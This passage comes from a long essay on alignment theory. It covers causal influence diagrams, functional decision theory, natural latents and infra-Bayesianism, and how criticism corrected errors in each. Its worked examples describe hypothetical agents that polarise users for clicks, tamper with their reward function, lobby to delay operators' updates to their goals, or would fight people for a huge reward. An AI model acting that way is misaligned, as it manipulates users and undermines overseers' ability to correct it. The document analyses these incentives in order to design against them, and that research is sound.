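*Agent Incentives* uses the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect the clicks:

posts → opinions → clicks

posts → clicks

The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want the system to change the user's opinions to get more clicks. Suppose that users start out moderate, that calm posts leave them moderate and that angry posts polarise them. They click on posts at these rates:

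| | Calm posts | Angry posts |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate user | 30% | 20% |
| Polarised user | 10% | 60% |

The system shows angry posts because they get a click rate of 60 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for calm posts. Angry posts get more clicks because they polarise the user first. If the system showed angry posts but the user's opinions stayed as calm posts would have left them, the click rate would fall to 20 per cent, so the system gains by changing the user's opinions. Everitt and his co-authors say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if giving that variable the value it would have had under some other decision changes the agent's expected utility under every optimal policy.

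Their path criterion detects such incentives without any numbers. A diagram with one decision D and a utility U allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if and only if arrows lead from D to X and on to U:

D → … → X → … → U

If there is no such path, no choice of numbers can create the incentive, because either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility. If there is a path, some choice of numbers creates the incentive, but the numbers in a particular system may not.

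The first version of this idea was too broad. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), Everitt, Pedro Ortega and two colleagues considered only whether an agent would benefit from controlling a variable. Carey, Langlois and colleagues pointed out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that by this definition a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so. They added the requirement that the path start at the decision. Everitt and Shane Legg co-wrote both papers, so the group was correcting its own work.

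The criterion also suggests a way to redesign the recommender. Instead of rewarding it for actual clicks, the designers can reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions:

original opinions → predicted clicks ← posts → new opinions

The new opinions no longer affect the reward, so the system no longer has an incentive to control them. In the worked example, the model predicts 30 per cent for calm posts and 20 per cent for angry ones, so the system shows calm posts. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it looks for posts the user would like.

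The redesign can fail. If engineers train the click model on people who have been reading angry posts for months, it may predict a 60 per cent click rate for angry posts, and the system will show those posts. *Agent Incentives* warns about this and suggests predicting the clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone. The system may also change opinions as a side effect. If moderate users clicked on 35 per cent of angry posts instead of 20, the redesigned system would choose angry posts and polarise people without gaining anything from the polarisation.

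### Redrawing the main safety proposals

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Kumar and colleagues applied the notation to the best-known proposals for safe advanced AI. They thought the proposals were hard to compare because each rested on different concepts and assumptions. For example, CIRL and reward modelling are both ways for a machine to learn what a person wants, but it isn't obvious how they differ.

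The diagrams show how CIRL and reward modelling differ. In CIRL, an arrow leads directly from the human's preferences to the reward. The robot never sees the reward and has to infer it from what the human does. In reward modelling, the preferences shape the human's feedback, the feedback trains a model, and the model's scores are the reward. The feedback also depends on what the agent has done, so a path leads from the agent's actions through the feedback to later rewards. The agent may therefore have an incentive to influence the feedback.

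The group also drew a question-answering system before and after a repair. Suppose the system earns reward for accurate forecasts and predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If investors trust it, they sell, the company goes bankrupt and the system gets full marks. The usual diagram of supervised learning has no arrow from the answer to the outcome, so it assumes this can't happen. Adding the arrow creates a path:

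answer → state of the world → reward

In Stuart Armstrong's proposed fix, the *counterfactual oracle*, the reward depends on what would have happened if nobody had read the answer. The redrawn diagram contains two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. Only the second copy has an arrow to the reward, and the answer can't affect that copy. This kind of diagram is called a twin network, and Alexander Balke and Pearl introduced it in 1994 for reasoning about counterfactuals.

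The redrawing also exposed the assumption in ordinary MDPs that the reward function never changes. In a real machine, a physical device computes the reward, and the agent may be able to tamper with that device. Giving the reward function a separate node at each time step reveals a path from the agent's actions through the reward function to later rewards. One fix is to have the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function.

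But researchers already knew about tampering and self-fulfilling predictions, so the diagrams made known problems clearer rather than revealing new ones. The modeller also decides how much detail to draw. An ordinary MDP diagram is still correct if the reward function is part of its single "state" node, but a reader can't see the problem until someone splits that node. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that modellers have this freedom. They also say the diagrams are poor at showing the effects of limited reasoning or malicious inputs, and at representing a system that stops behaving like an agent after it breaks or modifies itself.

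### Proving that the criteria miss nothing

A graphical criterion is *sound* if it never rules something out wrongly, and *complete* if it rules out everything that can be ruled out from the graph alone. Much of the later work concerned completeness for the value of information, which is how much more utility a decision-maker can get by observing something before deciding. In a safety problem, the observation might be a human's order to stop. If observing the order has no value to the agent, some optimal policy ignores it.

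Under the standard criterion, an observation is useless if it tells you nothing more about the utility that the decision can affect once you know the decision and everything else the decision-maker sees. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen tried to prove this criterion complete in 1999, but Everitt and colleagues found two faults in their argument. One was that Nielsen and Jensen's condition, taken literally, tested what an observation adds when you already know every observation, including that one, so the result was always nothing.

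The other fault was in the proof, which assumed that an observation is valuable if the utility depends on it. Suppose a picnic is worth 10 in the sun and 2 in the rain, and staying at home is worth 0. The weather affects the utility, but a forecast is worthless because the picnic is better than staying at home in both cases.

To prove completeness, one has to find numbers that make the observation valuable whenever the criterion fails to rule out that value. In the simplest case, an agent earns 1 for naming the result of a coin toss, so it gets 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 on average if it doesn't. For more complicated graphs, the proof encodes the answer. The agent has to guess a hidden bit u. It sees a random bit z and a second bit w, which is 0 if z and u match and 1 if they differ. Together, z and w reveal u, but w alone gives no information about u, so seeing z is worth 0.5.

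Everitt and his co-authors describe this as the first correct completeness proof for a single decision. They posted the result in 2019. In 2020, two papers co-authored by Elias Bareinboim reached it independently, one about imitation learning and the other about where to intervene and what to observe. This is some evidence that the theorem interested researchers outside alignment. The episode also shows that an established field can leave a faulty proof uncorrected for about twenty years, and that alignment researchers who borrow from the field can repair it.

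Most AI agents make many decisions, and a single-decision proof doesn't cover them. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) covers a large class of these cases. It proves that a criterion Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen published in 2000 is complete for observations of chance events. The criterion repeatedly deletes useless observations until none are left. The proof requires the diagram to be *soluble*, which means roughly that each decision-maker can find its best rule without knowing which rules governed earlier decisions. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done meets this condition.

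The paper then applied the theorem to CIRL and confirmed that observing the human's actions can be valuable to the robot, as CIRL's inventors had claimed informally. The same work also added the criterion to pycid, an open-source program for analysing influence diagrams that had previously handled this test only for single decisions.

Forgetful agents are harder to analyze. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example with two decisions. The first decision-maker sees a coin, and the second has to name the result but sees only what the first one did. If the first copies the coin, its action works as a message and the second always succeeds. Without the message, the second succeeds half the time. In 2020, Sanghack Lee and Bareinboim had published a criterion that covers such cases, but nobody knew whether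 it was complete. The 2024 paper proves that one of the criterion's conditions is necessary and leaves open whether the others are.

### Who reused the work

*Agent Incentives* lists six early applications of the diagrams, four of which share an author with it. Marcus Hutter co-wrote the fifth, and also co-wrote one of those four with Everitt. Only the sixth, Koen Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), has no such connection, although *Agent Incentives* thanks Holtman for feedback. The 2022 completeness paper cites another application from outside the group, Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's study of how recommender systems might tamper with their users.

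The work on completeness drew in more outsiders. The open question was already stated in the terms of causal inference, which was Lee's field and the source of his criterion. He joined Carey and Robin Evans of Oxford for the 2024 paper.

Researchers were still using the notation in 2025 and 2026. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) diagrams a language model's choice to run or reject a piece of code, with arrows from that choice to helpfulness and safety. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses CIDs to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists other uses, including definitions of deception and manipulation. It also notes that economists have been slow to adopt Pearl's causal graphs, so a formalism established in computer science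 can still be unfamiliar to many of the experts alignment researchers hope to reach.

Citations alone are weaker evidence of reuse. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) cites *Agent Incentives* alongside work on decision theory. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) cites the criteria mainly to distinguish them from its own project, installing incentives in a running system and measuring whether the system's behaviour changes.

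### Holtman's two agents

Holtman's 2020 paper describes an agent whose operators can replace its reward function through an input terminal. An ordinary agent would have a reason to interfere with this process. In his example, the agent runs a car factory and values a petrol car at 2 and an electric car at 1. After the agent's sixth action, the public decides it wants electric cars and updates the reward function to value a petrol car at −2. At each step, the agent can build ten cars of either type, or build nine petrol cars and lobby to delay the update.

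Suppose each act of lobbying delays the update by one step. It costs the agent one petrol car, worth 2, and gains it an extra step of petrol production, worth 20 instead of 10. The unprotected agent therefore lobbies. Holtman's safer agent receives a compensating payment when the update happens:

payment = V(old) − V(new)

V(old) is the total reward it could expect if the old function stayed in force, and V(new) is the same for the new one. If these are 200 and 100, it receives the difference, 100, so its expected total is 200 with or without the update. In this example it never lobbies. Alignment researchers call such designs *indifference methods*.

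Holtman then drew the agent as a CID and found that the diagram "also perfectly models" the unprotected agent. The diagram records what the reward depends on, but not the formula that computes it. Each agent can influence the terminal signal that its reward depends on, so both diagrams contain the path. This is consistent with the path criterion, since a path shows only that an incentive is possible. The payment cancels the incentive in the safer agent, but the diagram's arrows can't represent that.

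### One diagram for the world and one for the plan

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) solved the problem with two diagrams. The *learning world* shows what happens as the agent acts, observes and learns. The *planning world* shows the model in which the agent works out its best action, which it then performs in the learning world. A designer can deliberately make the planning world inaccurate.

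In Holtman's example, an agent can make ten paperclips, or it can use the terminal to enter a reward function that pays 10 to the power of 10,000 at every step. If its planning world is accurate, it enters the new function. Fighting the people in its way would be worthwhile even with a 1 per cent chance of winning. For the safer agent, Holtman redraws the planning world so that every future reward depends on the terminal's present signal. The agent can still change later signals, but they don't affect any reward, so it makes paperclips.

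According to Holtman, this agent behaves exactly like the one with compensating payments, but the second diagram shows why it has no direct incentive to control the signal. The earlier design needed dense proofs. The step also appears in the 2019 redrawing, where one repair for tampering was to judge the future by the current reward function.

But the missing path covers only the signal. The terminal belongs to the rest of the world, and the agent might take it apart for scrap metal. The agent may also have other reasons to manipulate people. In a second version of the car factory, people who see that an update has had no effect eventually disable the petrol-car equipment. The agent plans as if its reward function will never change, so in its plans the update fails and people disable the equipment. Delaying the update delays this. In simulations, the 2020 agent lobbied when each act of lobbying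 delayed the update by 0.4 to 0.8 of a step, but not when the delay was 0.3 or less, or 1 or more. The relevant path goes through people, and the diagram uses a single node for people and everything else except the terminal.

### Does the limit count against legibility?

Holtman's finding supports the claim that shared definitions help outsiders find faults. He reported it about a year and a half after the group's first paper on the diagrams, and anyone can check it by drawing both agents. He was also able to fix the problem while keeping the notation. In 2022 van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt acknowledged the general point that some properties "cannot be distinguished from a graphical perspective alone". They cited Holtman's 2020 paper but not the one with the two-diagram remedy.

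The finding is a bigger problem for the hope that a common language will make safety proposals easy to compare. Someone who saw only the single diagram could not have told the safer agent from the unprotected one. Holtman could tell them apart because he had defined both as MDPs and knew that their reward formulas differed. He even avoided Pearl's definitions in his proofs, because many readers find those definitions inaccessible, and built what he needed from MDPs instead.

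The single diagram can make a designer too cautious. It shows a possible incentive that the formula has removed, so the designer might reject a good proposal. A missing arrow is more dangerous, because the path criterion will then rule out an incentive that the real system has. The theorems can't reveal this error, but an engineer can spot it by realising that investors will read the forecast.

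## Frameworks with their own vocabulary, before and after translation

Incentive diagrams came from decision analysis, so many readers already knew the definitions. Functional decision theory, natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism started from concepts that alignment researchers invented. Researchers later restated parts of all three in mathematics that other fields use. If private vocabulary makes mistakes harder to find, critics should have found more of them after the restatement than before.

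### Functional decision theory

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has prepared two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. *Causal decision theory* compares what each act would bring about. It recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already in place and taking the clear box as well always adds $1,000. *Evidential decision theory* treats the act as evidence about the prediction. It recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so get $990,000 on average, while people who take both get $11,000.

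Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a third rule. The agent treats its choice as the output of a function f, a fixed procedure that turns a description x of the situation into an act. It then picks the output with the best results, counting every place where something computes f:

choice = the act a with the highest E[U | do(f(x) = a)]

The "do" is Pearl's notation for an intervention. If the predictor made her prediction by running f, then an output of "one box" would also have led her to fill the closed box, so the agent takes one box. Unlike an evidential agent, it ignores correlations that do not come from a shared computation. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. The agent can smoke if it likes, because its decision has no influence on the gene.

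The difficulty is that f is a mathematical function, so if it returns "two boxes", then "f returns one box" is false in the same way as "7 + 5 = 13". The agent still has to work out what would follow if f returned one box. The usual philosophical theories of "what if" make every consequence of an impossibility trivially true, so they can't be used to compare options. The agent choosing between $5 and $10 had much the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no general solution.

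The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal, which rejected it, and he published his objections on his blog in December 2018. He thought the paper made a significant point but left central ideas unclear and did not properly relate them to the existing literature. He also thought the theory was wrong. In one of his examples, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and used the same decision theory, so if the theory's output were "no children", the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist and be miserable, so under the theory he should have children.

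In September 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill objected on LessWrong that there may be no fact about which function a physical object computes. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign on exactly the results where ours shows none. The two calculators compute different functions if the foreign sign means "negative", but the same function in different notation if it means "positive". Functional decision theory needs a definite answer, because the best choice can depend on whether the predictor runs the agent's function or only something correlated with it.

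MacAskill also described a choice between two boxes, Left and Right. Taking Right costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put a bomb in Left if she predicted the agent would take Right, and she left a note saying that she did predict Right. Functional decision theory still recommends Left, although the agent will burn to death. Defenders replied that an agent disposed to take Left almost never finds a bomb there and saves $100 nearly every time. A better definition of f would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether to judge a choice by the situation the agent knows it is in or by how well the disposition does across all situations.

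Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein had meanwhile written a version for philosophers, "Cheating Death in Damascus", which starts from a puzzle that decision theorists had discussed since 1978. Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting there. A causal agent that expects to stay in Damascus thinks Death is there and wants to flee to Aleppo. Once it expects to flee, it thinks Death is in Aleppo and wants to stay. A functional agent sees that Death will be in whichever city its function selects, so it stays in Damascus to avoid a pointless journey. The *Journal of Philosophy* published the paper in 2020. The same theory had failed in one paper and passed review in another that had a philosopher as co-author and began with a familiar problem.

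"Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs", a 2023 paper by Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli, went further. A mechanised graph has an extra node for the rule that determines each variable. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's rule affects both its choice and the prediction:

prediction ← rule → choice

A causal reasoner intervenes on the choice, an evidential reasoner conditions on it, and a functional reasoner intervenes on the agent's decision rule. Since an agent could have had a different rule, the calculation no longer starts from a mathematical impossibility. But whoever draws the graph must decide whether the predictor's model depends on the same rule as the agent's choice, and MacAskill objected that there may be nothing that settles this. After translation, his objection is about whether one arrow belongs in the graph, and anyone who can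 read causal graphs can see that arrow and dispute it.

The philosophers found the main weaknesses in the untranslated version within two years of the 2017 paper, so the new vocabulary did not stop them. However, the paper's forerunners had been on LessWrong since about 2009, and Schwarz read the paper because a journal asked him to.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different minds will settle on roughly the same summaries of the world. A turning gear, for example, contains a vast number of atoms, but most observers need to know only its speed and temperature. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) explains the reasoning with a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse can predict how the cat's position and direction will affect it, but not how the movements of individual hairs will. If AI systems form the same concepts as people,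 it should be easier to find those concepts inside a system and to specify goals in terms of them.

According to *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, the key ideas go back to a series of posts from 2020. After Charlie Steiner and Steve Byrnes had published shorter criticisms, Chan, Lang and Jenner published a long critique in March 2023. All three belonged to the alignment community, and Lang did his part of the work in a training programme for alignment researchers.

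The critics had to write down much of the mathematics before they could criticise it. Two of the main theorems had existed for about a year and a half as proof sketches, and the critics were the first to formalise either in full. For a third group of results, Wentworth had written that he would ignore the subtleties, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later", but none had done so.

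They found that the theorems supported less than a casual reader might think. Wentworth had called it "basically proven" that a summary much smaller than the system can represent the information that matters far away. The theorems didn't establish anything about the summary's size, and he later agreed that he had claimed too much. Some theorems also applied only at infinite distance. A theory of what survives at infinity leaves out most of the concepts people use, such as the speed of a gear, which matters nearby but not in another galaxy.

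The most mathematical objection is that the definitions depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles drift together along a line. Their midpoint varies with a standard deviation of 10, and each particle's distance from the midpoint varies independently of the midpoint with a standard deviation of 1. The two positions then have a correlation of 0.98, so they carry nearly the same information. But a physicist could equally describe the pair by its midpoint and separation, which are independent and share no information. If abstractions are defined as shared information, the first description contains one and the second doesn't.

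Wentworth told the critics that one of his published theorems had a faulty proof sketch and might be false. The critics argued that precise statements make such errors easier to catch. A single counterexample refutes a formal claim, but a critic of a vague claim has to refute each of its possible readings.

### A theorem that lasted two months

By 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell were working with a more precise concept, the *natural latent*. A latent is a hidden variable that someone uses to explain what they observe. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* defines a latent Λ as natural if it approximately meets two conditions. The first is that the parts of the data are independent of one another once Λ is known. The second is that each part alone contains about as much information about Λ as all the parts together.

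*$500 Bounty Problem* gives the example of a coin labelled with its exact bias. Someone tosses it 200 times, counts the heads, and then repeats this. The first count doesn't help you predict the second if you already know the label, and either count gives you a similar estimate of the label if you don't. The label is a *stochastic* natural latent because neither count reveals it exactly. Whether the coin favours heads or tails is closer to a *deterministic* one, because either count will usually show which. For example, a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time gives about 140 heads, with a standard deviation of 6.5, so the count is almost certain to be above 100.

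Wentworth and Lorell believed that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good. In April 2025 they offered a bounty for a proof. In August they announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and expected almost all their later work on the subject to build on it.

The proof depended on another post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ each carry nearly all the available information about Λ. Discard Λ and draw a new value, Λ′, using X₂ alone. X₂ then carries all the information about Λ′ exactly. The theorem was that X₁ still carries nearly all of it: if both original errors were at most ε, the new error is at most 9ε. Wentworth and Lorell measured errors by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard quantity in information theory:

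KL(P, Q) = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

This is the average penalty for predicting with the distribution Q when events follow P. An outcome adds most to the penalty when it is fairly likely under P but very unlikely under Q.

The argument began by diluting Λ. With a small probability z the diluted variable reports Λ, and otherwise it reports a blank. This multiplies every error by z, so it seemed enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors. For these, Wentworth and Lorell used an approximation:

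KL(P, Q) ≈ 2 × Σ (√P − √Q)²

The sum is the square of a straight-line distance. The new distribution could be reached from its target in three short steps, and three steps of length r cover at most 3r. Squaring this gives the factor of nine.

About two months later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake. The approximation requires P/Q to be close to 1 for every outcome, but dilution shrinks the probabilities without bringing their ratios closer to 1. Suppose an outcome has probability 4z under P and z under Q, and a blank takes up the rest. When z is small, the KL divergence is about 2.55z and the approximation gives 2z, which is more than a fifth too low however small z becomes. If the outcome's probability under P is a million times its probability under Q, the true value is over six times the approximation.

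One of the authors first answered that the troublesome term still goes to zero, because it is multiplied by P. This is true, but the main term goes to zero just as quickly, so the relative error stays the same. After examining the counterexample, Wentworth and Lorell accepted that the step was invalid.

Gillen and Harwood's first counterexample had a ratio above ten, and a later one had a ratio that grows without limit. A simple case shows how this can happen. Two clerks record each customer of a shop as a member or a guest. One in a hundred of the members on the first clerk's list wins a prize, and guests on that list never win. Now redraw the prizes using only the second clerk's list:

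| First record | Second record | Share of customers | Original chance of a prize | Chance after redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Member | Half | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 |
| Guest | Guest | Almost half | 0 | 0 |
| Guest | Member | 1 in a million | 0 | About 1 in 100 |

Originally, the first record contains everything the two records together reveal about the prize, so one error is zero. Someone who sees only the second record estimates that the rare mismatched customer has a 1 per cent chance of winning the prize, when in fact she cannot win it. The average penalty for this is about 10⁻⁸.

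After the redrawing, she can win. Someone who sees only the first record thinks a guest's chance is about 1 in 50 million, so her actual chance is 500,000 times higher. The penalty depends on the logarithm of that ratio, which is about 13, and the average error rises to roughly 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. This is 13 times the original error. Rarer mismatches make the factor larger without limit, so no other constant could have saved the theorem. (The theorem assumed that no probability is exactly zero, but putting minute positive numbers in place of the zeros hardly changes the result.)

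A numerical test revealed the mistake after careful reading had missed it. Gillen wrote that he and Harwood had worked through the proof and felt confident of every step. They were running tests before trying to improve the constant. When one violated the bound, Gillen spent a day looking for a bug in his program. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases and dismissed them as numerical error. Their search had found a worst ratio of about four, which seemed to confirm the theorem. Gillen and Harwood recalculated with software that handles exact expressions, and the violation remained.

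### The repairs

Wentworth and Lorell reported the damage publicly as they assessed it. At one point they thought it more than 80 per cent likely that they had "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". They had cited the proof in the forum version of *Natural Latents*, a September 2025 paper, to explain why they used only deterministic latents, and they later added a note that the proof had failed.

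On 31 October, Lorell published a replacement for the resampling theorem. It uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q)/2

P is never more than twice M, so no outcome can cause a very large penalty. In the shop, the JS error only doubles when the prizes are redrawn. The square root of the JS divergence also obeys the triangle inequality, so the argument about short steps works without approximation. If the original errors are all at most ε, the new ones are at most (2√ε + √ε)² = 9ε, with the same factor of 9 that failed for KL.

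This did not restore the larger theorem, which Wentworth and Lorell had stated with KL errors. They were also unsure whether to adopt the new measure elsewhere, because they had chosen it partly to make the proof work.

Gillen and Harwood thought the larger theorem might be true anyway. Harwood noted in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that two crude deterministic latents are always available for a pair of variables X and Y. One copies Y, with an error of H(Y|X), the uncertainty left in Y once you know X. The other is a constant, with an error equal to the information X and Y share. For two fair coins that agree 99 per cent of the time, copying gives an error of 0.08 bits. For coins that agree 55 per cent of the time, the constant gives an error of 0.007 bits. At 89 per cent agreement, both errors are about half a bit, so neither latent is good and the theorem needs a better argument. In the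 numerical tests, the best deterministic latent was never more than about twice as bad as the best stochastic one.

In August 2026, a year after the original announcement, Lorell published a new proof of the larger theorem. He had spent about a month using AI models to find it and write it in Lean. The proof bounds the total deterministic error by 1,771 times the total stochastic error. Others soon reduced the constant to 96, although the true value may be close to 2. Lorell considered the argument too ugly to set out in prose. One reader worried that the AI might have proved something other than the intended statement. Another reader, who had already written an independent Lean version of the conjecture, derived that version from the new proof, which is a good check on the definitions.

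In this programme, a thorough critique of the informal claims took about three years to appear, while a refutation of a precise theorem took two months. The two cases had much else in common, including the forum and the leading researcher. The resampling post used many private terms, such as "redund", but it defined them using ordinary probability, so a counterexample could be a short list of numbers. The comparison is still imperfect, because Gillen and Harwood found the mistake while trying to extend the result during a project at Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations. A probability theorist could have followed the same steps, but would have had less reason to try.

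The natural abstraction hypothesis remains open. In 2024, *Abstractions are not Natural* disputed whether different minds would converge on the same summaries, and no theorem about an existing latent can show that they will.

### Infra-Bayesianism

A commenter on Chan, Lang and Jenner's critique added that a claim about what all minds learn needs learning theory, the study of how much data and computation learning takes. The commenter approached the question from *infra-Bayesianism*, a programme that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in forum posts in 2020.

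Suppose a machine prints a string of bits. Every second bit is 0, and the others come from a process too complicated for an ordinary Bayesian agent to model. Each of the agent's many hypotheses gives a probability to every possible string. None of them is correct, but the usual guarantees assume that one is. AIXI has the same problem in a world that contains another AIXI.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. In this example, it can be the set C of all distributions in which every second bit is 0. The true process belongs to C, even though the agent knows nothing about the remaining bits. The agent judges each action by its worst expected utility in the set:

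value(a) = the minimum of E[U | a] over all distributions in C

It can then bet confidently on every second bit and avoid depending on the others.

Reasoning with sets of distributions is much older. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, but the worst-case rule does, because the chance of black might be 0 while the chance of "black or yellow" is certainly two thirds. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989, and Peter Walley developed *imprecise probability* into a general theory in his 1991 book.

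Kosoy and Appel drew on this theory and added machinery for agents that learn. An agent that plans for the worst case may abandon a good plan halfway through, because the worst case can change as information arrives. For the same reason, it may refuse free information, as in Neth's criticism of the off-switch game. Infra-Bayesianism deals with this by pairing each measure of probability with a number that records utility from the possibilities that did not occur. The agent can then update without losing track of why it chose its plan. The posts introduced terms for these objects, such as "a-measures" and "infradistributions", which a specialist in imprecise probability would have had to learn before checking a proof.

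Kosoy's "Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits" (2024) recast part of the programme as a version of a standard problem. A bandit is a slot machine with several arms, and the player has to learn which arm to pull. In Kosoy's version each arm has a *credal set*, the usual term in imprecise probability for a set of distributions. Suppose arm A pays $1 with a probability that an adversary can move anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9, while arm B pays $1 half the time. Arm B has the better guarantee, since the adversary can hold A at 0.4. A player who pulls A a hundred times at that probability earns $40 on average, so her regret, the shortfall relative to B, is $10. Kosoy proved limits on how quickly such regret can grow.

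In "Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making" (2025), Appel and Kosoy extended an existing general theory of learning and decision-making to sets of distributions. They reported better bounds than earlier work for two known problems. Their general upper and lower bounds did not match, and they did not consider whether the algorithms were computationally efficient.

Learning-theory conferences usually keep referees' reports confidential, so it is hard to know whether reviewers caught errors that forum readers had missed. But the restatement lets an outside specialist compare Appel and Kosoy's bounds with the best earlier ones without having a view on alignment. The original posts offered few such comparisons. The bandit papers cover only part of the programme, though. Infra-Bayesianism was also meant to handle Newcomb's problem and agents that are part of the world they reason about,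 and a correct regret bound is little evidence that it does.

### What translation costs

Functional decision theory, natural latents and infra-Bayesianism all suggest a compromise between borrowing a whole theory and inventing one, which is to define a new concept in mathematics that others already know. In *Natural Latents* (2025), for example, Alice and Bob explain the same data with different latent variables, and Wentworth and Lorell ask when Bob's latent is certain to determine Alice's. Their main theorem proves that this is guaranteed if and only if Alice's latent is natural.

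Wentworth and Lorell usually state such results as diagrams. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates the theorem using only entropy and mutual information. Their assumptions imply the restated ones, and the conclusions are equivalent, so the translation loses nothing they had proved. For two parts of the data, A and B, the result follows from a short inequality:

H(Alice | Bob) ≤ I(A; B | Bob) + H(Alice | A) + H(Alice | B)

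The left side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains once you know Bob's. The first term on the right is the information that A and B still share once you know Bob's latent. The other two are the uncertainty about Alice's latent given A alone and given B alone. If these three terms are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02 bits, then Bob's latent determines Alice's to within 0.05 bits. A student of information theory can prove the inequality in a few lines, without using the theorem that failed.

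Someone has to do the translation, and it may bring little reward. Kosoy's first bandit paper came almost four years after the forum posts. A co-author of the 2023 critique later stood by its content but was unsure it had been useful, partly because people were discussing natural abstractions much less by then. A translator also has to understand both the new concept and the established field, which few people do.

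The larger risk is that a translation leaves out the property that made the concept important. Information theory measures how much information one variable carries about another, but not how hard that information is to extract. Suppose Bob's latent is an encrypted copy of Alice's, made with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Given his latent, the uncertainty about hers is zero, although no computer could in practice recover hers from his. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this objection in 2023. People who hope to find human concepts inside an AI system need to be able to read them, and the inequality doesn't guarantee that they can. A version of information theory already accounts for limits on computation, but Chan, Lang and Jenner warned that adapting the results to it could require important changes.

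## How vocabulary and venue decide whether criticism arrives and is answered

Gillen and Harwood refuted a theorem about natural latents because they were trying to improve it, and Wentworth and Lorell withdrew it because they took the counterexample seriously. Precise definitions made this possible but did not guarantee it. Someone competent has to read a claim, find the error and report it, and the people who made the claim have to respond. The chance of a correction is therefore a product:

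P(correction) = P(read) × P(found | read) × P(reported | found) × P(accepted | reported)

Suppose a competent outsider has a 10 per cent chance of reading a flawed paper, and each of the three later steps needed for a correction succeeds half the time. The chance of a correction is then 1.25 per cent. If familiar notation raises the chance that the outsider reads the paper to 40 per cent, the chance of a correction rises to 5 per cent. But if outsiders also meet a hostile reception, and the last two steps each succeed only a quarter of the time, the chance falls back to 1.25 per cent.

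### Longino's four conditions

The philosopher Helen Longino argues that scientists cannot make their work objective alone, because people rarely notice their own background assumptions. In her 2002 book *The Fate of Knowledge*, she sets four conditions that a community has to meet for criticism to work:

- *Public venues.* Critics can publish their objections where the community will see them, and the community values criticism as well as new results.
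- *Uptake.* The community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism. Members need not accept every objection, but they have to answer it.
- *Shared standards.* Critics and defenders accept some of the same tests of a good argument, so each can show the other that an objection is relevant.
- *Tempered equality of authority.* An argument's force doesn't depend on its author's status. The equality is "tempered" because expertise still counts.

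The 2016 reviewer's objection to Lemma 7 met all four conditions. Open Philanthropy published the review, MIRI revised the proof, both sides accepted the rules of probability, and the reviewer's anonymity kept status from affecting the exchange. An established formalism helps mainly by providing shared standards. It does little to make people answer criticism or to give a stranger's objection the same hearing as a colleague's.

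### A language or a solution?

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed CIRL with Stuart Russell and others and is now at MIT, criticised LessWrong in Twitter threads over several days. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied at length. The exchange probably dates from 2025, since one participant put it about two years after GPT-4's release in March 2023.

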